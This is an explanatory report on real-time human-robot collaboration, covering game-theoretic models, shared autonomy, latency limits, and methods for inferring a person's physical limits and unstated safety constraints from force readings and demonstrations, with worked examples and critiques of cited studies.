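# Real-Time Collaboration Between People and AI: Adapting to Human Differences and Learning Safety Constraints

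## People and machines acting at the same time on one task

Real-time collaboration between people and AI is a field within robotics and machine learning that studies machines that share a task with a person and act while the person acts. This report calls such a machine an AI partner. It may be a robot that holds the other end of a load, an exoskeleton strapped to a worker's legs, or a program that steers the second figure in a cooperative video game. The field's central difficulty is that people differ in strength, reach, skill and habit, and the same person is different after an hour of work. A chatbot doesn't face this difficulty because it waits for its turn, and neither does a factory robot behind a fence, because it repeats a fixed motion.

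A person and a robot could work together to carry a heavy table across a room. *Understanding human co-manipulation via motion and haptic information* (Shaw, Salmon and Killpack, 2025) studied this task with two people, using a table 1.3 metres long that weighed 25.3 kilograms and had force sensors in its handles. A virtual-reality headset showed the leader where the table had to go. The follower saw only the table, and neither person could speak, so the follower could learn about the goal only by feeling forces through the handles and observing the table's motion. A robot in the follower's place would have much the same information, namely the table's position and the wrench at its gripper, which consists of the three forces and three torques transmitted through the table.

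When a person and a robot carry a table together, both act at once. If the robot swings its end to the left, the person has to step round with it or let the table twist. If the person slows down for a doorway and the robot keeps walking, it pushes the table into them. Each has to choose its next move based on what the other is doing now, and neither can pause to think without still holding up the table.

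People are good at acting together on one task, but robots are not yet as good at it. Jensen, Salmon and Killpack (2021), in *Trends in Haptic Communication of Human-Human Dyads*, found that two people can coordinate by touch alone, although losing sight and speech significantly changed the torques and speeds. The literature review in *Human-robot planar co-manipulation of extended objects* (Mielke, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes several experiments in which pairs of people handled an object better than individuals did, but the advantage disappeared when one of those research groups introduced a robot.

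### The task as a game

Researchers usually model such a task as a two-player Markov game, also called a stochastic game. *Online Learning of Human Constraints from Feedback in Shared Autonomy* (Zhu, Le and colleagues, 2024) uses this model for a person and a robot moving a table together. Each state $s$ in the set $S$ describes where the table, the person and the robot are and how they are moving. The person chooses an action $a^H$ from the set $A^H$, and the robot chooses an action $a^R$ from the set $A^R$. The transition function $p(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ gives the probability of the next state $s'$ after both have acted. The person and the robot share a single reward $R(s, a^H, a^R)$, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

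A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. The robot has a policy $\pi_R$, which engineers can choose, and the person has a policy $\pi_H$, which they cannot. The return is the total reward over the $T$ steps of the task, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Out*, a simulated furniture-moving benchmark, state the aim for the case where the partner is a person whom the robot has never met:

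$$\pi_R^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_R} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_H \sim \mathcal{D}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi_R, \pi_H)} \left[ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R) \right]$$

The goal is to find the robot policy with the highest expected return, averaged over the people the robot might work with (the distribution $\mathcal{D}$) and the courses $\tau$ the task might take with each of them.

Developers have only a sample of $\mathcal{D}$, and for one of the two challenges in *Moving Out* the sample was 36 college students with joysticks. A high average can also hide bad results with some people. A policy that scores 10 with nine people in ten and −20 with the tenth averages 7, so it ranks higher under the formula than a policy that scores 6 with everybody. If the −20 stands for a back injury, most people would want the second policy, which is one reason for keeping safety outside the reward.

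A shared reward does not settle who does what either. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a game with three actions, which can be read as three ways of turning the table through a door. The team earns 10 if both players choose the first way, 6 if both choose the second, and 4 if both choose the third. If one chooses the first and the other the second, the team loses 20, and mixing the third with either of the others earns nothing. A single controller choosing for both players would pick the first way and earn 10. But if each player learns separately while the other is still acting at random, the first way averages (10 − 20 + 0)/3, or about −3.33, the second about −4.67, and the third about 1.33. Both players end up choosing the third way and earning 4, because uncertainty about the partner makes the best plan look risky.

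### How a partner learns, and how two share control

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The program acts, receives reward, and shifts towards the actions that led to more reward over time. The standard methods assume that the rules of the environment do not change. Garrido-Merchán proves that a partner with a fixed policy does not violate this assumption, because the partner becomes part of the environment and the game reduces to a one-agent problem. If the partner is also learning, this reduction fails because the environment changes as the partner learns. An intermediate case is a partner with an internal memory that the learner cannot observe, which gives a one-agent problem with a hidden state. Fatigue fits this case fairly well, since it builds up over the task and no sensor measures it directly.

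In self-play, the program trains with copies of itself as partners. The method needs no human data and has produced champions in competitive games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argued that this success does not carry over to cooperation, using two small game trees to show why. In the competitive tree, the program plans for a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the person blunders. In the cooperative tree, it plans for a perfect teammate and expects 8 points, but the team gets only 1 if the person blunders. Copies can also settle on private conventions. They mention programs for the cooperative card game Hanabi that came to use a hint about the colours red or yellow to mean "your newest card is playable", which no human teammate would guess.

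Behaviour cloning uses recordings of human play to train a policy to reproduce the action that the person took in each situation. The policy can perform poorly in situations that the recordings don't cover well. Some of the cloned players that Carroll and colleagues built for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, repeatedly walked into each other until the researchers added a rule that forced a random move. Even so, a cloned policy can also serve as a human proxy, a program that stands in for a person while another program is trained or tested.

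Shared autonomy is an arrangement of control and can go with any of these training methods. The person and the machine both control the same task at once. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, review several ways to divide the work, such as handing control back and forth or letting the person place a robotic hand while the machine sets its grip. The most fluid way blends the two commands:

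$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_H + \alpha\,u_R$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the person has full control, and with $\alpha = 1$ the machine does. Many systems raise $\alpha$ as the machine becomes more certain of the person's goal. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps it at 0.8 so that the person always keeps some control. That control is limited. At the cap, if the person gives a full command to the left and the robot gives a full command to the right, the result is motion to the right at 60 per cent strength, until the robot's confidence falls and $\alpha$ falls with it. When both hold a real table, there is no $\alpha$ to set, because their forces add up on the table.

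### Four kinds of constraint

Researchers use the word "constraint" for at least four things, and a method that handles one may not help with the others.

| Constraint | With the table | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|
| The person's physical limits | How much this carrier can lift, and how high, right now | The robot must learn them, and they drift |
| The robot's joint limits | The range and top speed of each joint | The manufacturer supplies them in advance |
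| The physics of the task | The table fits through the door only at certain angles | Exact in a simulator; partly unknown for a real object that nobody has weighed |
| Safety constraints | The most force with which the robot may press on a person | A standard or a designer sets them; the robot must infer any rule that nobody wrote down |

Zhu and colleagues distinguish sharply between the first two rows. The robot's limits are built in, while the person's are unknown, specific to that person, and change with fatigue. Kang and colleagues include physical conditions in the transition function, so a pair of actions that breaks one leaves the state unchanged. For example, two people moving a long sofa through a narrow doorway must hold it by the short sides and move in step; otherwise, the sofa stays in the room.

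Unlike physical limits, safety constraints can be violated. A robot can crush a hand while staying within its joint limits, and a person can lift a load that is within their strength but hurts their back days later.

Fifth, people differ in their preferences. One carrier likes to walk backwards, another hates it, and another wants to go slowly. A partner that ignores a preference makes the work unpleasant, but a person may give one up for a good enough reason, which they can't do with a physical trait such as arm length. *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2026) shows how a controller can treat preferences differently from fixed limits. The robot carries a container past obstacles with a person at the other end, and at every step it solves a small optimisation problem. Smooth commands and a comfortable arm posture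 are weighted terms, so the solver can sacrifice a little of one for the other. These are the designers' preferences about the robot rather than the user's. Speed limits and obstacles are hard inequalities. The base may approach a wall at no more than half its clearance per second, however much the weighted terms would gain from going faster. This allows half a metre per second from one metre away and 10 centimetres per second from 20 centimetres away.

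When someone pulls back on the table, the robot can't easily tell whether they have reached the limit of their strength or want another route. Zhu and colleagues propose to learn a person's limits during the work from the forces the person applies, and this requires telling those two cases apart.

### How people differ

People vary widely in physical strength. *International norms for adult handgrip strength* (Tomkinson, Lang and colleagues, 2024) pools grip tests from 2.4 million adults in 69 countries and regions, treats grip as a good marker of general strength, and gives separate norms for each sex and age. *Handgrip strength reference values and dynapenia risk thresholds* reports on a much smaller sample from Lima, where the median grip was 34.7 kilograms for men in their twenties and 20.7 kilograms for women in their sixties. Strength also varied among people of the same sex and similar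 age. Among the 23 men in their fifties, the tenth percentile was 18.8 kilograms and the ninetieth was 38.6, about twice as high. A robot that estimated its partner's strength from age and sex could therefore be badly wrong. A grip test also lasts only seconds, so it doesn't measure how long someone can keep carrying a table.

People's skills and habits vary independently of their physical abilities. Kang and colleagues note that one person waits for help with large items, another is passive, and a third handles small items alone. A machine that mistakes such a habit for a physical limit will give help that the person doesn't want.

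A person can also change during a task. Fatigue reduces what they can do and learning improves how they do it, so the two can have opposite effects on the same measurement. Their movements also vary randomly from one attempt to the next. Zhu and colleagues had two operators each carry an object with a robot five times. The forces differed between the operators, and also between runs with the same operator. They attribute the difference between operators to strength and height. That may be right, but the experiment is better evidence that people differ than of the cause, because two people are too few to distinguish the effects of strength from those of habit.

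### A tenth of a second

The simulated world in *Moving Out* runs at 10 steps a second, so the AI partner has 100 milliseconds to read the state, predict what the person will do, choose an action and send it. If it takes longer, the situation has already changed by the time it acts. The AI partner that Kang and colleagues built samples four candidate actions for itself and four for the person, predicts where each would lead, and takes the best. More candidates could have improved its choices, but four was as many as it could handle at that speed.

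In the trials of Yang and Mavrogiannis, the container moved at about half a metre per second under the best controller, or about 5 centimetres in 100 milliseconds. Recognising an intention also takes time. Shaw and colleagues cite earlier work in which a force counted as deliberate if it stayed above 5 newtons for more than 100 milliseconds, so one whole step passes before the robot begins to respond.

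Large language models take far longer than this. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) found that language models directing a humanoid robot had median delays per command of 4.4 to 5.9 seconds for three cloud models and 1.26 seconds for a small model on a local graphics card. In 4.4 seconds the container would have moved more than two metres. The models in that test were small, but stronger models are also too slow. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 50 web and game tasks in which the screen keeps changing. Claude Opus 5 completed 70 per cent of them when the clock stopped while it reasoned, but only 14 per cent when the clock kept running. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and the models every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. The one model that answered in under a second solved only 8 per cent of the tasks in all three attempts, so speed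 alone is not enough. *GPTNT* (Parekh and colleagues, 2026), a bomb-defusal game for two models, also keeps the clock running, so every word a model generates uses up some of the team's time.

The figure of 0.87 seconds suggests that people do not make a new plan every 100 milliseconds, so engineers usually run several loops at different speeds. *DPMT* (2025) pairs a large model that works out what the person intends with a smaller one that picks the next move. Yang and Mavrogiannis predict the motion of the load 20 times a second and adjust to the person's push 500 times a second. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* concludes that, for safety, simple monitors on board the robot should handle anything time-critical, and the language model should make only decisions at the pace of conversation.

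A fast control loop can still respond slowly if its input is delayed. The force sensor in the carrying trials was noisy, so Yang and Mavrogiannis smoothed its signal with a filter, which alone adds a lag of roughly 200 milliseconds. They think this lag helped set off the oscillation they saw before the suction gripper lost the container in two trials.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The analysis of the three-action game above proves that any two players who share a goal and learn in the way it assumes can miss the best outcome, but a proof cannot establish whether people learn that way.

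Physical measurements, such as grip tests or the forces on a table's handles, show the range of people a robot has to expect. Most were taken without a robot, and people may behave differently with one.

Simulation lets researchers run thousands of repetitions, change one thing at a time, and test partners and objects that would be too risky to use in a laboratory. Its weakness is that the human partner is also a program. In a closed-loop test this program reacts to what the AI partner does, but in an open-loop test it only replays recorded human actions, so the simulated person keeps walking even after the robot drops the table.

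Only trials with people can show how people respond, including how they adapt to the machine, but these trials tend to be short and small. Yang and Mavrogiannis ran 108 trials with six members of their own research group, and did not ask them how the robot felt to work with. None of the trials ended in a collision, but 36 collision-free runs with one controller are still compatible with a true collision rate of about 8 in 100.

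Evidence about rarer harms has to come from workplaces, where injury records cover many workers over years. These records include people who are tired or in a hurry, as workers ordinarily are. But they seldom show what the robot's policy was doing at the time, or how many hours passed without an accident, which is needed to calculate an injury rate.

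## Formal models of what a person can and cannot do

To stay within a person's limits, a robot has to work out those limits from what the person does. That takes a model of how people choose their actions, including the times when they choose badly. Most work in this area starts from the Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality. It assumes that a person usually takes the best action but sometimes takes a worse one, and that small mistakes are more common than large ones. For a person and a robot carrying a table, the model is

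$$\pi_H(a^H \mid s, a^R) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s, a^H, a^R)/\beta\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q(s, a', a^R)/\beta\right)}$$

$Q(s, a^H, a^R)$ is the pair's expected return if the person does $a^H$ while the robot does $a^R$. The temperature $\beta$ sets how random the person's choice is. If stepping left is worth 2 and stepping right is worth 1, the person steps left 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 52 per cent at 10, which is close to a coin toss, and practically always at 0.1.

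Zhu and colleagues use $\beta$ for the temperature, while *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) uses it for the inverse temperature, so that a large $\beta$ means a nearly perfect chooser. The formula printed by Zhu and colleagues also puts $\beta$ outside the exponent, where it cancels out. This is presumably a mistake, since they describe $\beta$ as the parameter that adjusts randomness.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* gives a justification for the Boltzmann model. Many patterns of choice are possible for someone who settles for good-enough options, so that their average reward falls short of the best possible by a fixed amount. The Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy of these patterns, so it adds no further assumptions about the person. This is a good reason to use the model when nothing else is known about someone, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

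People often make the same mistake repeatedly, which random noise doesn't capture. In an example from *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023), an agent in a maze can look only a few positions ahead. It walks to a blue star, although it prefers an orange one when both are within its range. No reward function would make all of its paths optimal, but a limit on look-ahead explains them. A carrier who plans only two steps ahead might likewise bring the table to every doorway at the wrong angle, and a robot could mistake this for a preference or a stiff shoulder. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the Boltzmann model can't explain someone's behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from the behaviour alone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also argues that noise doesn't account for all the ways people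 fail to act optimally.

### Adding a limit

A physical limit enters the model as a restriction on the actions available. Let $\mathcal{A}^H_\theta$ be the set of actions that a person with limits $\theta$ can perform now. Actions outside the set get probability zero, and the rest share the probability as before:

$$\pi_H(a^H \mid s, a^R, \theta) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s, a^H, a^R)/\beta\right)}{\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}^H_\theta} \exp\left(Q(s, a', a^R)/\beta\right)} \quad \text{for } a^H \in \mathcal{A}^H_\theta$$

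A robot can badly misjudge what a person wants if its model leaves out the person's limits. Suppose someone is putting boxes away, and a box is worth 3 on the top shelf, 2 on the middle shelf and 0 on the floor. With a temperature of 1 and no limit, the person should use the middle shelf 26 per cent of the time, so the probability of ten middle-shelf boxes in a row is about 1 in 700,000. If the person can't reach the top shelf, the probability is 28 per cent. A robot whose model omits limits can explain the run only by changing the values, so it will conclude that the person likes the middle shelf best. It will then put its own boxes there too, although it would help most by filling the top shelf.

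### A refused load

The same ambiguity arises when a person turns something down. Suppose that a person can lift either 10 or 20 kilograms, that the robot starts with even odds, and that the person declines a 15-kilogram load. Someone with the lower limit declines such a load with probability 0.95 (a few people try anyway), and someone with the higher limit declines it with probability 0.30, because they don't feel like it or have misjudged the weight. Bayes' rule gives

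$$P(10 \mid \text{declines}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.30} = 0.76$$

The result depends heavily on the 0.30, which is a guess about willingness and error. If strong people declined 80 per cent of such requests, the belief in the lower limit would rise only to 0.54.

Asking again and getting a second refusal would raise the belief to 0.91 if the two refusals were independent, but a person who didn't want to carry anything a minute ago probably still doesn't. To represent this, suppose that one person in four is currently unwilling to carry anything and declines every load, whatever their strength. A willing person declines a load above their limit with probability 14/15 and mistakenly declines a load below it with probability 1/15. These numbers reproduce the 0.95 and the 0.30, and they split the refusal into four cases.

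| Case | Before | After declining 15 kg | Then accepts 8 kg | Then declines 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit 10 kg, willing | 0.375 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Limit 10 kg, unwilling | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Limit 20 kg, willing | 0.375 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Limit 20 kg, unwilling | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.45 |

The belief in the lower limit is still 0.76 after the first refusal, but there is now a 40 per cent chance that the person is unwilling, in which case the refusal is not evidence about their strength. If the person declines a second request to carry 15 kilograms, the belief rises only to 0.78. A request to carry 8 kilograms is far more informative because both kinds of person can lift it. If the person accepts, the belief in the lower limit rises to 0.93. If they decline, it falls back to 0.54, and the robot can be 91 per cent sure that they are unwilling.

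This test works only if an unwilling person refuses light loads as well as heavy ones. Someone who can lift 15 kilograms but avoids heavy loads for fear of back pain would decline the 15-kilogram load and accept the 8-kilogram one, as a weaker person would.

Fatigue causes a different problem, because the calculation treats the limit as fixed. Suppose the person has accepted the 15-kilogram load ten times. Each acceptance is 14 times as likely under the higher limit (0.70 against 0.05), so the odds in favour of that limit are now about 290 billion to one. If the person then tires and starts to decline, a robot that treats the refusals as independent needs 23 of them in a row before it rates the two limits as equally likely. If the model instead includes a 2 per cent chance before each lift that the person's limit has dropped to 10 kilograms, three refusals are enough. However, the estimate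 of a person's strength then never becomes quite certain, and a few refusals for other reasons can make it too low.

### Asking the person, or measuring the muscles

The simplest way to separate inability from unwillingness is to let people say which it is. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, did this in a shopping game in which a person and a robot took turns picking items from a table. Only the person knew the shopping list. The rules barred the person from picking up a bottle of corrosive cleaning agent, and the robot could not grasp small sweets. If the robot ignored the person's limits, it would infer from their never taking the cleaning agent that it wasn't on the list. But the person could also make a gesture that meant "I want this but can't pick it up".

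Their model splits every action into an attempt and an outcome:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{\tilde a \in \{\text{success},\, \text{failure}\}} P(s' \mid s, \tilde a)\, P(\tilde a \mid a)$$

The first factor is the physics of the world and the second is the agent's capability, which the robot estimates by counting successes and failures. The robot keeps these counts from round to round but has to infer the shopping list again each round. It also receives a small reward for teaching the person what the robot can't do, for example by hovering over the sweets.

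Lee and colleagues recruited 28 people, excluded four who failed a consistency check, and compared this robot with one that inferred only the person's goal. Teams with the first robot scored significantly higher over the last three of five rounds, and those participants reported more trust in it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought the robot understood their capabilities. The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from modelling the person, because the first robot also taught people about itself. The limits were also rules of the game, so they stayed fixed and every participant knew them exactly, whereas people rarely know the limits of their own strength that well.

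A person in the middle of a lift may not have time to gesture. In *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability for Assist-as-Needed Upper-Limb Robots*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used muscle signals instead, with a robot worn on the arm that helps bend the elbow. If the arm strays from the expected path, the person is either aiming somewhere else or too weak to follow it. Sensors on the upper arm measure how hard the muscles are working, and a model of the arm's mechanics estimates the torque the muscles produce. The controller treats a mismatch between effort and torque as evidence that the person's capability has changed, and a steady push against the robot as evidence of a new goal. It uses both signals to compute a weight between 0 and 1. The controller changes the path when the weight is high, and when it is low revises its estimate of the person's capability, which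 determines how much the robot helps.

Nine healthy participants reached for targets at three heights with no load, a light load or a heavy load on the wrist. The controller did not receive the target heights. The weight averaged 0.49 for the middle target without a load. It rose to 0.57 for the low target and 0.62 for the high one, and fell to 0.38 and 0.40 for the middle target with the two loads. Changing the target height and adding a load therefore moved the weight in opposite directions, though not very far.

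Some of the main improvement, a tracking error of 0.017 radians against 0.127 for a conventional controller, follows from how the error is measured. The error is the distance between the arm and the controller's own reference path, and only the new controller moves that path towards where the arm is going. A version that estimated both quantities without the weight reached 0.041, which was not statistically significantly different from the full method. A load on the wrist also makes the task harder without making the person weaker, so fatigue is a closer test of reduced capability. After participants had tired their arms by lifting weights, the average capability estimate fell from about 46 to 37 newton-metres, but with nine people this drop was not significant either.

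### Learning limits from force

Nobody wants to attach muscle sensors to a colleague before moving a table. Zhu and colleagues propose to learn the person's limits from the force sensor that the robot already has. They begin by defining a feasible joint-action set, which they call a trust region:

$$\mathcal{A}_\theta = \{(a^R, a^H) : C_{H_\theta} \le (a^R, a^H) \le C_R\}$$

$C_R$ stands for the robot's limits and $C_{H_\theta}$ for the person's. The person's limit forms the lower bound, perhaps because the bounds apply to the robot's share of the work. If the load weighs 25 kilograms, the person can hold 10 and the robot can hold 20, then the robot has to take between 15 and 20. If the person tires and can hold only 6, the range shrinks to between 19 and 20. The robot then follows the Boltzmann formula for its own actions, restricted to pairs inside the set. As written, the robot's policy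 takes the person's current action as an input, and the person's policy takes the robot's. When both act at once, neither input is available, so in practice the robot would have to predict the person's action or use the previous one.

To find the lower bound, the robot needs examples of joint actions inside the set and outside it. Zhu and colleagues label these examples using the wrench $w_h$ that the person applies to push the robot away from what it was about to do. If $w_h$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$, the robot's current policy gets a positive label, meaning that it is inside the set. Otherwise the label is negative.

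The labelled examples then train a constraint model, $C_{H_\theta} = f(a^R, a^H, s, w_h; \theta)$. In the simplest case its boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a straight line in a space with many dimensions, with the positive examples on one side and the negative ones on the other. The training signal is the binary cross-entropy loss. For a label $y$ of 1 or 0, and a model that gives probability $p$ to the positive label, the loss is

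$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

The loss is small for a confident correct prediction (0.11 for $p = 0.9$ when $y = 1$) and large for a confident wrong one (2.30 for $p = 0.1$). Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the total loss. Because new labels arrive throughout the carry, the boundary could in principle adjust as the person tires.

The labelling rule contradicts the assumption behind it. Zhu and colleagues assume that people apply the extra wrench when they reach their physical limit, and their opening illustration shows a person pulling the object back from a robot that has ignored those limits. A strong pull should therefore mean that the robot has left the feasible set, but the rule counts it as a positive example. Their explanation is that a reading below the threshold means no human action is detected, possibly because the person is outside the region where they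 can work at all.

That explanation fits some situations. If the robot lifts its end so high that the person loses their grip, the force drops to nothing and the rule correctly gives a negative label. But the rule marks the robot's behaviour as acceptable if the person hauls the table back because it is too heavy, and as unacceptable if the two are walking comfortably in step and the person has no reason to correct anything. Reversing the labels would correct these last two cases but mislabel the first. Labelling very low and very high forces negative and moderate ones positive might do better, but it still couldn't distinguish a person who can't go on from one who wants to take another route.

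The wrench has six components, three in newtons and three in newton-metres. The paper also doesn't explain how to compare them with a single threshold, or give a value for that threshold. A person who holds up half of a 25-kilogram table applies more than 120 newtons, so the robot would need to distinguish the force used to correct it from the force used to carry the table. More seriously, $w_h$ is an input to the constraint model and also determines the label. The model could therefore fit its training data perfectly by checking whether $w_h$ exceeds $\delta$, without learning anything about which joint actions suit the person.

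None of this has been tested. The experiment consists of the ten carries described earlier, with a compliant robot that moved when pushed. The forces differed between the two operators, which is a reason to want a personal model, but Zhu and colleagues did not train the constraint model on those forces or report how well it predicts. The group does not appear to have published a trained version since. A fair test would measure each person's lifting strength and reach beforehand, record the reason for each pull, and check whether the learned boundary matched.

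### Estimating capability from the robot's own choices

In the doctoral thesis *Robot Adaptability to People with Different Capabilities through Reinforcement Learning* (University of Leeds), Sun (2024) takes a more abstract approach and tests it far more thoroughly. Sun defines a capability as a yes-or-no property of a person that a robot's action requires. For example, a robot guide may drive fast only if the visitor can walk fast, and asking someone to open a door is useful only if they can open it. Sun does not consider why a person can't do something.

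Before it meets anyone, the robot learns in simulation the best policy $\pi^*$ for every combination of capabilities $c$. It then starts work with a new person, goes on learning by trial and error, and after every few actions asks which of the stored policies its own recent behaviour most resembles:

$$P(c \mid \tau) = \frac{P(c)\prod_{i=1}^{l} \pi^*(a_i \mid s_{i-1}, c)}{\sum_k P(k) \prod_{i=1}^{l} \pi^*(a_i \mid s_{i-1}, k)}$$

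$P(c)$ is the belief before the latest batch of $l$ actions, and $\tau$ is the record of states and actions in that batch. If fast driving keeps leaving the visitor behind, the robot loses reward and starts to drive slowly. Its behaviour then resembles the best policy for a slow walker, so the estimate shifts towards a slow walker. Sun compares this strategy with two others. One uses only the frequency of each action and gave less stable estimates. The other also uses the frequency of each state and did about as well, but it works only when the states can be counted.

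Unusually, the formula does not directly include the person's behaviour. Sun assumes that capabilities affect only the robot's choice of action and not what happens next, so the transition probabilities cancel. This assumption is false in the thesis's own navigation task, where the state includes how far the person has fallen behind, which depends on how fast they can walk. The formula therefore leaves out the most direct evidence of the person's capabilities, which can affect the estimate only indirectly, through the rewards. The starting policy matters for the same reason. Suppose that the best policy for a slow walker drives slowly nine times in ten, and the best policy for a fast walker does so one time in ten. A robot that begins with the cautious policy and drives slowly four times will multiply the odds of a slow walker by 6,561, however fast the person can actually walk. Sun did find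 that early estimates leaned towards the starting policy. A policy trained on people with random capabilities was a compromise between a bold start and a cautious one, and performed relatively well.

The estimates also guide exploration, in which the robot occasionally tries untried actions, as reinforcement learning requires. Ordinary exploration picks actions at random, so the robot may repeatedly ask someone to open a door they can't open. One version, which Sun calls RLC, still picks at random but excludes actions that require capabilities the person seems to lack. In another, RLC-Policy, the robot also tries actions from the stored policy for the estimated capabilities.

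Sun tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a robot led a person through a building with two doors that only the person could open. In the other, the robot and the person sorted coloured objects on a board, and some simulated people confused red with orange or could not swap two objects at once. The estimates moved to the correct side for every combination of capabilities, usually early in the learning. Both kinds of guided exploration earned more reward than ordinary learning at the start, with RLC-Policy earning the most, but in the navigation task the differences had mostly disappeared by the end. The thesis calls an environment "dynamic" when the objects start in random positions. The simulated people's capabilities stayed the same throughout, so these results don't show whether the method can track someone whose capabilities change as they tire.

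In the third task, a wheeled robot and a person searched six rooms of a real building for four objects. The task involved four capabilities, including fast walking and locating a hidden speaker by its sound. The robot's estimates fluctuated but ended up correct for the three combinations tested, out of 16 possible, and it earned more reward than a robot with ordinary learning. Because of the pandemic, Sun was the only participant, and must have pretended to lack some capabilities while knowing how the algorithm worked. Each search took 20 to 30 minutes, so a run of 20 searches took about seven to ten hours.

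The number of stored policies doubles with each added capability, so four capabilities need 16 policies and ten would need 1,024. Yes-or-no capabilities also suit opening doors better than lifting loads, because the robot needs to know how many kilograms a person can lift. And because the method estimates capabilities from reward, it gives the same estimate for a person who won't open the door as for one who can't. This may matter little for the robot's next move, but it matters over a longer period, because an unwilling person may agree later and a tired one may recover. Sun advises against switching actions off while the estimates are still unstable, because an action disabled by mistake tends to stay disabled. Likewise, a robot that has stopped offering someone the 15-kilogram load cannot find out that they could now lift it.

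## Inferring safety constraints from human demonstrations

People follow many safety rules without stating them. Two movers might carry a table the long way round a glass cabinet without thinking to tell a robot that the direct route is off limits. Inverse constraint learning is meant to infer such rules from recordings of people doing the task. The algorithm is given the reward, such as a higher score for shorter routes. When demonstrators accept less reward than was available, it searches for the prohibition that best explains the difference.

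Most of these methods take the reward as given. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) explain that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. If the given reward is incomplete, the learner can mistake a preference for a constraint. For example, if a mover takes the long way because the floor is smoother there, but the reward counts only distance, the learner will infer a rule against the short way.

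### The maximum-likelihood method

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the Boltzmann model to whole paths instead of single actions. Let $R(\xi)$ be the total reward of a path $\xi$, and let $C$ be a set of prohibitions. A path that breaks one of them has probability zero. The probability of any other path is

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\xi')}$$

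The scale of the reward here also sets how random the demonstrator is. If the $N$ demonstrations in the data $\mathcal{D}$ are independent and $C$ allows all of them, their joint probability is

$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} e^{R(\xi)}$$

The product does not depend on $C$, so the learner can raise this probability only by making $Z(C)$ smaller. If all sets of prohibitions are equally likely beforehand, the best set allows every path that somebody took and rules out the untaken paths to which the learner had assigned the most total probability.

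Checking every combination of prohibitions would take too long, so Scobee and Sastry add them one at a time. Each prohibition rules out a single state, action or feature of the environment, and at each step the algorithm picks the one that removes the most remaining probability. They prove that this greedy procedure always removes at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best possible set of the same size. The algorithm stops when another prohibition would only slightly reduce the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions and the demonstrations, which is zero when the predicted and observed frequencies match.

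Suppose three routes have costs of 4, 5 and 6, the reward is minus the cost, and a demonstrator takes the middle route ten times.

| Forbidden routes | Chance of the cost-4 route | Chance of the cost-5 route | Chance of the cost-6 route | Chance of ten trips by the cost-5 route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Cost 4 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.044 |
| Cost 4 and cost 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

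The algorithm forbids the shortest route first because it is far more probable than the longest one. This seems right, since the demonstrator passed up a better route ten times. But also forbidding the longest route makes the demonstrations even more likely, although its length is already reason enough to avoid it.

The stopping rule doesn't prevent this. When every trip follows the same route, the KL divergence is minus the natural logarithm of that route's probability, so it falls from 1.41 to 0.31 with the first ban and to 0 with the second. Both decreases exceed the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments. The KL divergence also doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, so the algorithm would forbid both routes after a single trip.

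The size of the method's error here depends on how random it assumes the demonstrator to be. With the randomness assumed in the table, a demonstrator barred only from the lowest-cost route would take the longest one about once in four trips, so never taking it in ten trips is some evidence that it is banned too. If the method instead assumes a more careful demonstrator, for whom each unit of cost counts four times as much, the middle route already has a probability of 0.98 after the first ban. The second ban then reduces the divergence by only 0.02, so the algorithm stops.

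Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked across a room to a fixed goal. They first learned a reward from walks across the empty floor, then placed an obstacle in the way and used the algorithm to locate it from the new walks. They divided the floor into one-foot squares. The algorithm found the obstacle in the centre but also marked three free squares as forbidden. It left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked because the squares it had already forbidden made people unlikely to reach them. In a simulated grid with 100 demonstrations, it likewise missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would have no reason to make that move.

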